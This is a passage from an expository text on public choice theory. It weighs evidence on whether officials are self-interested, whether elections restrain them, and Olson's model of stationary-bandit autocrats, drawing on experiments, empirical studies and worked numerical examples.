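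With a minimum of 5, agents gave about 25 points on average when free and 12 when controlled. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, agents gave more when controlled, about 25 points compared with 17 when free. So the weakest control did the most damage, because it offended generous agents and got little more from selfish ones. A constitution that puts minor checks on every office but leaves large abuses unchecked would have the same fault. But the experiment is not a reason to drop strong checks.

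Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two weaker treatments four times, with 476 people. They again found that control made some agents less generous, but usually not by enough to outweigh its benefits. In another experiment, control reduced generosity when the minimum applied to one player but not when it applied to both. That is encouraging for constitutions, since a rule that binds every holder of an office, whichever party wins, does not single anyone out for distrust.

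Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Richard Titmuss reported in 1970 that many blood donors stopped giving once they were paid, but later studies found that some incentives increased donations. Perino, Panzone and Swanson (2011), in *Crowding-in, crowding-out and over-crowding*, tested ways of getting supermarket shoppers to choose food with a smaller carbon footprint. Labels and bans both strengthened the shoppers' own wish to do so, and a ban is the closest of these measures to a constitutional limit. Frey still wanted checks on rulers. He found that the chance to vote on policy in Swiss referendums, which also check politicians, tended to raise civic virtue.

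Brennan and Buchanan's argument points the opposite way from Frey's. They call it Gresham's law, after the tendency of bad money to drive out good, and trace it to Thomas Hobbes. Suppose two people get 30 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 31 and leaves the other with nothing. A selfish person always defects. Someone who values another person's gain at a tenth of their own would rather cooperate with a cooperator, which is worth 33 to them, than defect, which is worth 31. Against a defector, cooperating is worth about 3 to them and defecting 22. They will therefore cooperate only if they are about 90 per cent sure that the other person will, and Brennan and Buchanan reach the same threshold in their own example. If one person in five is selfish and nobody can tell which, the decent majority will defect as well. A rule that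 reliably punishes defection could get the majority to cooperate again, even though most of them never needed the threat of punishment to behave well.

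## Objections to the claim that officials are self-interested

Brennan and Buchanan could use *homo economicus* to draft a constitution without claiming that many officials resemble him. But public choice theorists have also used him to explain what governments do, which requires the assumption of self-interest to be at least roughly true. Some critics object that the assumption has no content, because its defenders can call any motive self-interest. Others think it is false of many voters and officials, or that it has produced poor predictions. A few economists accept that politicians are selfish but deny that bad policy follows, because competition for office restrains them.

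### Calling every motive self-interest

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, explained how economists can make egoism true by definition. If someone picks x when y is available, the economist concludes that the person prefers x, gives x a higher number than y and calls that number the person's utility. Anyone whose choices are consistent then appears to maximise their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Under this definition, a clerk who takes bribes counts as self-interested, and so does a colleague who loses her job for reporting the bribes.

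Sen granted that defining self-interest as consistent choice still has some content, since people could choose inconsistently. But inconsistency is hard to test for. Someone who orders fish on Monday and beef on Tuesday may be inconsistent, may like variety, or may have changed tastes. Consistency also gives no reason to expect bad government. The benevolent planner always chooses the allocation it ranks highest, so on this definition the planner is as self-interested as any consistent official. To distinguish the two, public choice critics have to define self-interest more narrowly, for example as the pursuit of money, re-election or a quiet life.

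The claim that officials are self-interested needs its own evidence, because showing that they do not pursue the general good does not establish it. Sen criticised the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth for treating egoism as established once he had shown that people do not act for the good of all. People can also act for their families, friends, local communities or classes. A minister who favours her home region without benefiting herself is not acting selfishly, but she is not acting for the good of all either.

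Sen also distinguished sympathy from what he called commitment. With sympathy, another person's suffering upsets you, so helping them makes you feel better, and an economist can count that as part of your own welfare. With commitment, you act because you think something is wrong, even if you will be no better off. Peacock explains that, for Sen, people who follow a moral rule of cooperation can satisfy their own preferences better than people who each pursue those preferences directly. In Brennan and Buchanan's example of cooperation and defection, two rule-followers would end up better off than two egoists.

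### Public spirit among voters and officials

The Harvard public management scholar Steven Kelman argued in *Public Choice and Public Spirit* (1987) that self-interest could not explain some of the largest changes in American policy of the previous twenty years. Congress passed environmental and safety laws to benefit scattered consumers, despite opposition from well-organised producers. It later deregulated airlines and trucking, although the industries wanted to keep their protection. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge gathered research on other motives in *Beyond Self-Interest* (1990), which also reprinted Sen's essay.

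The Swedish political scientist Leif Lewin reviewed the evidence group by group in *Self-Interest and Public Interest in Western Politics* (1991) and found that most studies of voters describe people who care mainly about the national economy. This is weaker evidence of public spirit than it looks, because someone worried about their own job might also watch the national economy. But even Munger (2011), who defends public choice against Lewin in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, accepts that Lewin's evidence about voters and politicians is valid.

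Public choice can explain why voters might be less selfish than shoppers. Suppose a tax would cost a voter £1,000 and pay for something she thinks is right, and her vote has one chance in a million of deciding the result. Voting for the tax then costs her an expected 0.1p, so even a slight wish to do the right thing will outweigh it. FEE's *Public Choice* (1988), an article from an American free-market foundation, gives this kind of reason for thinking that ideas of the public interest often count for more in politics than private interest does. Gordon Tullock had made a similar point in 1984, noting that people who rarely give more than 5 per cent of their income to charity may still vote for aid to the poor. People have the same motives in the market and the voting booth, as behavioural symmetry requires, but being generous costs them less when they vote.

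Legislators also don't vote as a simple model of self-interest predicts. If they cared only about keeping their seats, they would follow their voters. Levitt (1996), in *How Do Senators Vote?*, estimated that voters' preferences get only a quarter of the weight in American senators' decisions. The party line has some influence, but the senator's own ideology matters most.

A newer study, *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025), measures voters' opinions more directly by using referendums. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. The study used 33 such laws in ten states to compare 4,192 votes by legislators with the votes their own districts later cast on the same law. Legislators sided with the district majority 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected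 by chance. When their ideology agreed with the district's majority, they voted with it 93 per cent of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed their ideology 72 per cent of the time.

Some of those legislators may have misread their voters, but Alaska's could hardly have misread theirs in 2000. Less than four years after voters had banned a form of aerial wolf hunting, the legislature allowed it again by large majorities. Voters then repealed the new law, with majorities for repeal in 29 of the 40 House districts. Laws that citizens challenge are probably less popular than most, so legislators may agree with their districts more often on ordinary laws.

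Munger says that a legislator who votes for her own ideology is pursuing her self-interest, because she is doing what she wants instead of what her voters want. Sen objected to this kind of reasoning. If following one's ideology and following the voters both count as selfish, no roll-call vote could contradict the theory. Levitt's and Matsusaka's results are better read as evidence against the claim that politicians care only about re-election. They do not show that legislators serve the public, since an ideology can be mistaken or can suit a legislator's friends and donors.

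Research on unelected officials mostly uses questionnaires about what James Perry and Lois Wise in 1990 called public service motivation. Public employees often score higher than private ones, but respondents have a reason to flatter themselves. Paul Gregg and colleagues (2011) studied behaviour instead, and found that workers in British health, education and social care were more likely to do unpaid overtime for public or non-profit employers than for private firms. This was apparently because people already willing to do it chose public or non-profit employers.

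### Predictions about turnout and budgets

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) that economic theories of politics had seldom been properly tested and had mostly done badly when they were. Turnout was one of their main cases. If the better candidate's victory is worth £10,000 to a voter and her vote has one chance in a million of deciding the election, voting is worth 1p to her, too little to justify the walk to the polling station. The theory therefore predicts that hardly anyone will vote, but tens of millions of people do. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook had added a term for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which makes the theory consistent with people voting. But the sense of duty then explains the turnout, and unless someone measures it separately, the theory could fit any level of turnout.

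Munger complains that Green and Shapiro treated rational choice as pure theory and so did not credit its supporters with their own empirical work. They cited a paper by Munger and Gary Cox, as if it came from outside the school, to show that close races raise turnout because party elites put resources into them. Munger also argues that critics need a rival theory. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle compared this to the first rule of wing-walking, which is not to let go of one thing until you have hold of another. Green and Shapiro replied that this would be more persuasive if they could be confident that the aircraft had left the ground. Shepsle's rule is reasonable for scholars deciding what to work on next, but it is less helpful for deciding how much power to give a government. Someone making that decision may do better to admit ignorance than to rely on a theory that has failed.

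The best-known prediction about officials comes from William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget. He also assumed that the bureau knows what its services cost, that the legislature knows only what they are worth to it, and that the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose Q units are worth 100Q − Q²/2 to the legislature and each costs 60 to produce. The efficient output is 40 units, where the last unit is worth 60. These units cost 2,400 and are worth 3,200, a gain of 800. The bureau instead offers 80 units for 4,800, double the efficient output and budget. The legislature has no reason to refuse, because it values them at 4,800. But the 40 extra units cost 800 more than they are worth, which cancels the gain.

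This result depends on the bureau's bargaining power as much as on its motives. A legislature that learned the unit cost and chose the quantity itself would order 40 units, however much the bureau wanted to grow. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1982) tested the role of bargaining power using school budgets in Oregon, where school boards proposed spending and voters could only accept or reject it. If voters rejected the proposal, spending reverted to a level fixed by law. Where that level was low, boards could threaten voters with a worse alternative, and spending was higher, as the model predicts.

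Tests have given only limited support to the claim that officials seek larger budgets out of self-interest. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) found little sign that American federal employees earned more when their agencies grew, which weakens the case that they want growth for higher pay. Julie Dolan (2002) found that senior federal executives wanted less spending than the general public did in most policy areas. André Blais and Stéphane Dion, who edited a collection of such research in 1991, concluded that officials usually ask for larger budgets, but that the evidence that they maximise them was much weaker. Niskanen later revised his theory so that officials maximise the discretionary budget, the part left over after the bureau has paid for what it must produce, instead of the total budget.

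Munger defends the original idea that officials seek bigger budgets with figures for American federal spending, which rose from $5,500 a person in 1970 to $12,300 in 2010, adjusted for inflation. But nearly 60 per cent of that rise came after 2000, in a decade of two wars and a financial crisis, and growing pension and health payments would raise spending even if no official wanted a bigger budget. His argument about the politics of oversight is more convincing. Legislators from farm districts tend to supervise the agriculture department, and they want its budget to grow as much as its officials do, so the officials don't need to deceive them to get more money.

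### Elections as a check on selfish politicians

Wittman (1989), in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results*, accepted the economists' view that politicians are self-interested but rejected their conclusion that democracy therefore works badly. He argued that competition for votes should make selfish politicians serve voters, just as competition makes selfish shopkeepers serve their customers. In his view, democratic markets work as well as economic ones, and earlier writers had exaggerated how easily politicians can deceive or ignore the public. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's lecture notes, Wittman thought claims of political failure relied on implausible assumptions, such as extremely stupid voters, a serious lack of competition or very high costs of negotiation.

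Wittman argues that any large waste in government should not last, because it gives some ambitious politician a chance to win votes by removing it. The pollution tax shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. The majority chose a tax of 40, although the efficient tax of 20 would have added 200 to the total surplus. A party that wanted only to win could offer the lower tax, with payments between the groups that left each about 67 better off, and everyone would vote for it.

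The party would have to collect money from the people who buy the product and pay it to the other two groups, so it would need to identify these people and convince them that it would do this. A third party could also offer two of the groups slightly more at the expense of the third, as in the earlier example of parties dividing 300 among three voters. But such competition changes who gets the surplus and does not necessarily shrink it.

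Caplan's main reply is that voters can share mistaken beliefs, so their errors do not always cancel out. If one voter in ten knows which of two candidates is better and the rest vote at random, the better candidate wins with 55 per cent of the vote. If the rest instead favour the worse candidate by 60 to 40, the better one gets 46 per cent and loses. Caplan argues in *From Friedman to Wittman* that studies of public opinion, especially about economics, find many such shared errors. LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* quotes Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who go further and call election outcomes "essentially random choices among the available parties".

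Sutter (2002), in *The Democratic Efficiency Debate and Definitions of Political Equilibrium*, traces the dispute partly to different methods and definitions of equilibrium. If economists treat every obstacle to reform as unavoidable, any policy that lasts will look efficient, and the claim of efficiency is then as empty as the egoism Sen described. A hostile reviewer in Mises Daily points out that by the time of his 1995 book, *The Myth of Democratic Failure*, Wittman had retreated from saying that political markets work as well as economic ones to saying that both work well.

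Term limits can be used to test how much elections restrain politicians, because a politician who cannot run again has less to fear from voters. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied American governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending changed when a governor could not run again, but only under Democrats. They also found that state incomes fell in those periods. But when they extended the data to the 1990s, the effect on taxes and spending faded.

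Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, offered an explanation. Many states had moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, so more of the governors in their last term had already been re-elected once. To separate the effect of seeking re-election from the effect of voters choosing more competent governors, they compared first-term governors who could run again with those who could not, and then compared last-term governors who had won re-election with those who had never faced it. In the states that switched, taxes and spending per person were 3 to 5 per cent lower when a first-term governor could run again, and lower by about the same amount when a last-term governor had already won re-election. Economic growth was also about 0.7 percentage points higher under first-term governors who could run again. By this account, elections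 both motivate governors and remove the weaker ones. Voters who wanted better schools might not see lower spending as a sign of good government, but few voters would object to faster growth.

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan 2011) measures selfishness more directly. Federal auditors in Brazil inspected municipalities chosen by lottery and reported how much public money had gone missing. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors who could not, and the gap was larger where people had less access to information. Second-term mayors had had longer to learn how to steal, which may explain some of the gap, but they had also survived an election that should have removed some of the worst. These results support Wittman only in part, because mayors who could run again still misappropriated 73 per cent as much as those who could not.

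Matsusaka, by contrast, found almost no effect of elections on how legislators vote. Legislators in close districts, or with another election ahead, voted as their constituents wanted only slightly more often than other legislators. This may be because a legislator casts hundreds of votes that few people notice and shares responsibility for each with many colleagues, whereas a mayor controls a budget. Elections may also be better at discouraging theft, which almost every voter opposes, than at changing the mind of a politician who believes in a policy.

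### Mixed motives and the choice of politicians

Defenders of public choice can accept much of this evidence, because the critique requires only that some officials sometimes respond to private rewards in ways voters cannot fully detect. Timothy Besley's *Principled Agents?* (2006) models this with two kinds of politician, those who share voters' goals and those who do not.

A simplified version has two terms. Six politicians in ten are good and always govern well. The other four are selfish, and voters cannot tell the two types apart. A selfish politician always exploits the last term, because no election follows it. In the first term, half of the selfish ones behave well because a second term is worth more to them than what they could take in the first. Voters re-elect anyone who governs well and replace anyone else with a new candidate from the same pool.

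The chance of good government in the first term is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. In the second term it is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, because good incumbents stay in office and voters replace one incumbent in five, with a 0.6 chance that the replacement is good. Without elections, the chance would be 0.6 in both terms. If the prospect of re-election made every selfish politician behave in the first term, that term would always go well, but voters would learn nothing and the chance would drop to 0.6 in the second. If it made none of them behave, the chances would be 0.6 and then 0.84. In *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm use similar reasoning to defend term limits. Politicians with less to gain from re-election act more on their own preferences, which helps voters identify those who do not share theirs. A two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off.

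The share of good politicians depends on who wants the job. Brennan and Buchanan expected power to attract people who would exploit it, but the evidence varies by country. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) paid students in Bangalore according to the dice rolls they reported, and those who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark and found that the more honest students were more likely to want to work in government. Denmark has little corruption, so dishonest people would probably earn more outside government.

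Pay might also affect who becomes an official. If high salaries attracted people who cared only about money, a government would have to choose between able officials and public-spirited ones. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) tested this when a Mexican federal programme was hiring development workers for poor municipalities. They randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites a salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores, and their answers to questions about public service showed no sign of weaker motivation. The experiment studied who applied for junior posts, so it offers little evidence about how people behave once they have real power.

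### How much of the critique needs selfishness

Munger writes that "motivational assumptions are nearly inconsequential" to public choice, because an altruistic voter has no more reason to study economic policy than a selfish one. Niskanen similarly thought that dedicated officials might seek larger budgets because they believe in their service. For example, an official who knows every school that needs a new roof but has never seen the hospital's waiting list will ask for more school money even without seeking personal gain.

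Munger slightly overstates his case. The mayors who stole less when they faced re-election were responding to private gain, and Brennan and Buchanan's Leviathan government would have no reason to maximise revenue if it did not want the surplus. Predictions about theft or revenue maximisation are therefore only as reliable as the assumption that officials are self-interested. The arguments from officials' partial knowledge and sincere disagreements would hold even if nobody in government were selfish.

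Suppose an environment minister with no private stake in the pollution tax believes that each unit of output does 40 of damage, when it does 20. The minister will set a tax of 40, as the self-interested majority did, with the same loss to society. A financial audit would not reveal the mistake, because no money is missing. A selfish minister might lower the tax to keep the job, but a sincerely mistaken one may prefer to lose the job than lower the tax. The tax will then come down only if someone corrects the estimate or overrules the minister.

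## When a selfish ruler still provides public goods

A dictator who never faces an election has less to fear from voters than the American governors and Brazilian mayors who behaved better while they could run again, yet many dictators have kept order, built roads and enforced contracts. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why a ruler might do these things for entirely selfish reasons.

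### From roving bandits to settled rulers

Olson started from anarchy, where everyone would gain from peace. A band of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers can keep the peace by agreement because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a population of a million, someone who helps keep the peace bears the full burden of helping but gets only about a millionth of the benefit, so few people help. Roving bandits, Olson's term for thieves who move from place to place, then take whatever they find. A roving bandit who spares a farmer's seed corn only leaves it for the next bandit. Farmers who expect to lose their crops stop planting, and soon there is little left to steal.

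Olson found his answer while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, but Feng also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the large force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he took their property every year and the bandits soon moved on.

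Olson called a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit, someone who holds a territory for a long time and taxes it instead of plundering it once. If he keeps other thieves out and takes only a regular share, his subjects know they can keep the rest, so they plant, save and invest, and he takes the next year's share from a larger total. He also gains from protecting their lives, and from paying for roads or courts whenever these add enough to taxable income. Olson thought most governments of large populations began this way rather than through a social contract.

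A selfish ruler spends on his subjects because he has what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total income large enough that he gains from making the society more productive. A ruler who collects a third of any rise in income will pay for public goods until the last pound spent raises national income by three pounds, because that brings in one pound of tax. By the same arithmetic, a lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income has little reason to give up a transfer unless it costs society a hundred times what the lobby gains.

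But a ruler who wants more income also has a reason to tax as much as he can. Olson had read about an Italian villager who defended monarchy on the grounds that a king owns his country and so repairs it, as the owner of a house repairs faulty wiring. Olson agreed that ownership gives a ruler a reason to maintain the country, but he compared a dictator to someone who owns everything in it, including its people's labour, and charges a monopoly price for all of it. Dictators can also spend almost unlimited amounts on armies, prestige and new territory, even if their personal tastes are modest.

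### How much a dictator taxes and spends

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this argument into a model. Let G be spending on public goods, T the tax rate and Y(G, T) total income, which rises with G and falls with T. The autocrat maximises

TY(G, T) − G,

which is tax revenue minus the cost of public goods. Brennan and Buchanan's Leviathan had to spend a fixed share of its revenue on public goods, whereas this ruler buys them only because they raise revenue. Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, write out the two conditions for the ruler's best policy. He raises the tax rate until a further rise would shrink income by enough to cancel the extra revenue. He spends on public goods until one more unit raises income by 1/T, since he collects only a fraction T of the increase.

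Suppose income is Y = 16 × √G × (1 − T), where G is spending on public goods and T is the tax rate, so that nobody can produce anything without public goods. Tax revenue is 16√G × T(1 − T), which is largest at a tax rate of 50 per cent, whatever G is. At that rate the ruler's surplus is 4√G − G, which is largest when G is 4. Income is then 16 and tax revenue is 8, of which the ruler spends half on public goods and keeps half. His subjects keep the other 8. The last unit of public goods adds 2 to income, but the ruler provides no more because he collects only 1 of that in tax, which just covers the unit's cost.

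A benevolent planner limited to the same kind of tax would collect only enough to pay for public goods, so TY = G. Then √G = 16T(1 − T), and the subjects keep 256T(1 − T)³, which is largest at a tax rate of 25 per cent. At that rate, the planner spends 9 on public goods, income rises to 36 and the subjects keep 27. The planner spends more than twice as much on public goods as the autocrat with half the tax rate, because income is higher and the ruler keeps none of the revenue.

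The autocrat's subjects are 19 worse off than the planner's, and he gains only 4. If he kept the 50 per cent tax but spent all the revenue on public goods, G would be 16 and his subjects would keep 16. So the higher tax rate accounts for 11 of their loss, and the revenue he keeps for himself accounts for the other 8.

With a lump-sum tax, a ruler can run an economy efficiently without caring about anyone in it. Income would be 16√G, and both rulers would choose public goods of 64, leaving another 64 to consume. The planner would let the subjects have that 64, while the autocrat, like Leviathan, could leave them with only enough to survive.

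Elected local councils would not solve the problem either, according to Azfar and McGuire. If a council in the example added 1 percentage point to the autocrat's 50 per cent tax and spent all the proceeds on public goods, its voters would keep about 7.8 instead of 8. The extra tax would further discourage work, and the autocrat would take half of any income the new spending created, so a council that served its voters would do nothing.

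A ruler who spends more on the public than another also does not necessarily care more about them. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) used a later version of the model in which people choose how much to work. He found that an autocrat may then provide more public goods than a benevolent government. The autocrat's heavy taxes shrink the tax base so much that he invests more to make up some of the loss.

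### A majority with a stake in the economy

A ruling group that also earns income in the market has a reason to tax less than an autocrat. In the example, cutting the tax rate from 50 to 49 per cent would lower revenue by about 0.003 and raise after-tax market income by 0.32. An autocrat would lose slightly, but a group that shared the tax revenue and earned a third of market income would gain about 0.10.

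If a ruling group earns a share F of market income, it maximises F(1 − T)Y + TY − G, which is its after-tax earnings plus the tax revenue it doesn't spend on public goods. In the example, its preferred tax rate is (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F), as long as that rate raises enough to pay for the public goods it wants. The table compares three cases.

| Who decides | Tax rate | Public goods | Total income | Revenue kept by rulers | After-tax market income |
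|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 50% | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Group earning a fifth of market income | 37.5% | 6.25 | 25 | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| Group earning a third or more, or a planner | 25% | 9 | 36 | 0 | 27 |

When the group earns exactly a third, its preferred tax just pays for the public goods it wants. A group that earns more than a third would prefer a lower tax, but it would have to give up public goods that are worth more to it than the tax cut. So it makes the same choice as the planner, and treats people who have no vote as well as it treats itself. McGuire and Olson call such a group "super-encompassing". The one-third threshold is specific to this example, but McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, shows that the general model always has some threshold below 100 per cent.

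*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) describes a similar threshold when an elite chooses between stealing and providing public goods. Suppose each unit of output taken from other people is worth 0.02 to each person if the elite spends it on a public good. An elite of 20 would rather steal, because splitting the unit gives each member 0.05. Each member of an elite of 100 would get only 0.01 by stealing, so that elite provides the public good. In this model, an elite large enough to choose public goods has no reason to extend the vote further.

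This is the most hopeful result in the theory, since it reaches the planner's policy without a benevolent planner. But it depends on everyone facing the same tax rate and benefiting from the same public goods. McGuire also considers a government that can treat one group as an internal colony. Suppose a country has two halves, each with income of 16 × √G × (1 − T), and one half controls the government. If each half governed itself, both would keep 27. But the ruling half, even if it were perfectly democratic at home, could act as an autocrat towards the other, taxing it at 50 per cent, spending 4 on public goods there and bringing home a surplus of 4. With that surplus, it could pay for its own public goods with a tax of only about 16 per cent. It would then keep about 38, while the other half would keep 8.

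### Rulers who do not expect to last

These calculations assume a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time. Suppose a ruler can collect 10 a year in tax from a mill, or seize it and sell it for 80. Ignoring interest, taxing the mill would bring in 200 for a ruler who expects 20 more years in power but only 50 for one who expects 5, so the second ruler would seize it. Olson argues that a ruler with little time left also gains from refusing to repay loans and from printing money to spend, and that a ruler with no future in power behaves like a roving bandit.

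Even a secure ruler has trouble convincing subjects that their property is safe. He would gain if people believed his promise never to seize a mill, because they would build more of them, but no court can hold him to the promise if he can overrule every judge. An illness or a plot could also make him expect a shorter reign, which would give him more reason to seize property now. People therefore build fewer mills than they would if they trusted him. Olson admitted that, for this reason, his basic model was too optimistic about dictators.

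Olson thought the same problem explained why subjects might sincerely wish the king a long life. Hereditary succession rarely produces the most able ruler, but a king who wants his son to inherit a rich country has a reason to look beyond his own death. Elected politicians often have even shorter horizons than dictators, but Olson argued that people in a secure democracy rely on courts and laws that outlast any government, which is why they sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren.

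### Rulers whom citizens can replace

Later economists asked what happens if citizens can punish a ruler who takes too much. In *Political Economy of Mechanisms* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2008), a self-interested politician controls everything the country produces. Each year, citizens see how much he took and decide whether to keep or replace him. If he seizes a whole year's output, he loses office and gets nothing afterwards, so citizens need to let him have enough each year to make staying in office worth more to him than seizing that output.

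Suppose output is 100 a year and the politician values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. A steady 10 a year is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100, just enough to keep him from seizing the year's output. If he values each year's income at half of the previous year's, he needs 50 a year. Citizens must therefore pay an impatient ruler much more to prevent a seizure.

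Citizens also lose some output. The more they produce, the more the politician could seize, so each extra unit of output means paying him more. This acts like a tax, so under the best arrangement for citizens, they work and save less than they would if nobody could seize their output. Acemoglu and colleagues show that these losses disappear in the long run if the politician is at least as patient as the citizens, but persist if he is less patient. In the best arrangement, citizens never replace him, because a politician who expects to stay has more to lose. This differs from the case for term limits, in which new elections help voters find better politicians. In this model all politicians are identical, so voters learn nothing by trying a new one.

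In a related model, *Markets Versus Governments* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2006) replaces Mirrlees's benevolent planner with a selfish ruler. If the ruler takes more than the agreed share of output, citizens punish him by stopping work. This threat would weaken if machines could do the citizens' jobs.

In both models, citizens carry out the punishment together. Olson's reasoning suggests that they may fail to, since each person who joins a revolt or a general strike takes a risk for only a tiny share of the benefit. He thought this was why determined dictators often survive even when they cause terrible suffering. A ruler who has just seized a year's output can also spend some of it on soldiers.

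Acemoglu (2005) argues in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* that a ruler can be too weak as well as too strong. In one version of his model, citizens can hide their income, which limits how much tax the ruler can charge. In the earlier example, if the selfish ruler cannot charge more than 25 per cent, he spends 2.25 on public goods and his subjects keep 13.5, which is better than the 8 they keep when he charges 50 per cent. If he cannot charge more than 5 per cent, he spends only about 0.14 and his subjects keep about 5.5, so they would be better off without the limit. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a selfish ruler's revenue as low as possible. Brennan and Buchanan's model does not capture this problem because it fixes the share of revenue that Leviathan spends on public goods.

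Acemoglu's model also helps explain a pattern that does not fit Olson's theory well. Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle* summarizes the theory as predicting that secure autocrats should tax less than insecure ones, and self-interested majorities less than either. But Acemoglu compared countries in the 1990s and found that central governments collected a larger share of national income where rulers faced stronger constraints. Part of the reason may be that official revenue leaves out what some rulers take illegally, which in a country such as Zaire may have exceeded the taxes. Acemoglu's own explanation is that citizens who can easily replace a government will accept high taxes as long as it spends enough of the money on public goods. A government's share of national income is therefore a poor measure of how selfish it is.

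### Whether dictators behave like owners

The economist Tyler Cowen objects, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, while Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power or something stranger. Olson had partly anticipated this, since on his account Stalin wanted revenue for the sake of power. He wrote that the Soviet dictators spent a large share of national output on their own preferences, and that Stalin found a way to extract more than any earlier regime, which paid for a superpower's army.

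The reply works less well for Mao. The famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and a ruler who wanted the largest possible tax revenue would have wanted to keep them alive and working. Olson's defenders could say that Mao misjudged his policy's results, or that he valued something more than revenue. But if they allow a ruler to have any goal at all, the theory no longer predicts that a secure dictator will look after his subjects, and it becomes as empty as the definition of self-interest that Sen criticised.

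Cowen's other objection is that a stationary bandit has more to lose than a roving one, so he may resist reform more fiercely because he fears that a richer and freer population would overthrow him. McGuire and Olson's ruler doesn't have this worry, because he spends nothing on staying in power. Suppose that in the worked example he could expect to rule for 10 years if he spent 4 on public goods, but for 20 years if he spent 1, because better roads and schools would help his opponents to organise. He would keep 4 a year with the higher spending, or 40 in total, and 3 a year with the lower spending, or 60 in total. So he chooses to keep the country poor, partly because of the same long horizon that protected the mill.

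South Korea under General Park shows that a dictator may also promote growth while keeping control. Acemoglu describes Park as a highly authoritarian ruler who used state resources to help the country industrialise, in alliance with large business groups as long as they did not threaten his power.

### Growth under dictators and democracies

Olson expected growth under a dictator to last only one or two reigns. He pointed out that all the countries that had become richest and kept growing across generations were stable democracies. He also cited Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer's finding that cities in medieval and early modern Europe grew much faster under less autocratic governments. These comparisons fit his theory, but prosperity may also help democracy survive, and trading cities may have been better able to resist kings.

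More recent figures show a smaller gap in average growth. Between 1960 and 2010, income grew by an average of 1.79 per cent a year in autocracies and 2.33 per cent in democracies, but growth rates varied almost three times as much among autocracies as among democracies. In Olson's theory, such differences come mainly from how long rulers expect to stay in power, but they could also come from differences between the rulers themselves.

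Economists cannot tell whether leaders affect growth just by comparing growth under different leaders, because growth also affects who is in power. As *National Leadership and Economic Growth* explains, coups are less likely when the economy is doing well, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, dealt with this problem by studying leaders who died in office, since the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents. Growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

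This result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which a ruler's position determines policy. If growth changes when one dictator replaces another, the position alone cannot explain it, although the new ruler may feel less secure than the old one, which could also affect growth. The contrast with democracies is less certain because the comparison included only 22 democratic leaders, too few to rule out an effect on growth.

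*Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025) tries to estimate how much each leader contributed to growth, compared with other leaders of the same country. An earlier version found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and that leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely to have one than leaders of democracies. Many of the leaders who did have one were surprises, because average growth during a leader's time in office was almost useless as a measure of that leader's contribution. Both studies could be right that leaders matter, since a pattern can be clear across dozens of leaders' deaths even when the data on any one leader are too noisy to show it. But Easterly and Pennings's findings weaken the claim that autocrats matter more, and suggest that a boom under a ruler like Park is poor evidence that the ruler caused it.

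Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so a simple comparison of income before and after can mislead. To deal with this, they allowed for each country's recent income, as well as for lasting differences between countries. They found similar effects when they used waves of democratisation in the surrounding region to predict which countries would change. Much of the gain seemed to come from higher investment, more schooling and better health, as McGuire and Olson's model would suggest if power passed to people with a larger stake in the economy. The estimate could still be too high if countries that became democratic adopted other useful reforms at the same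 time.

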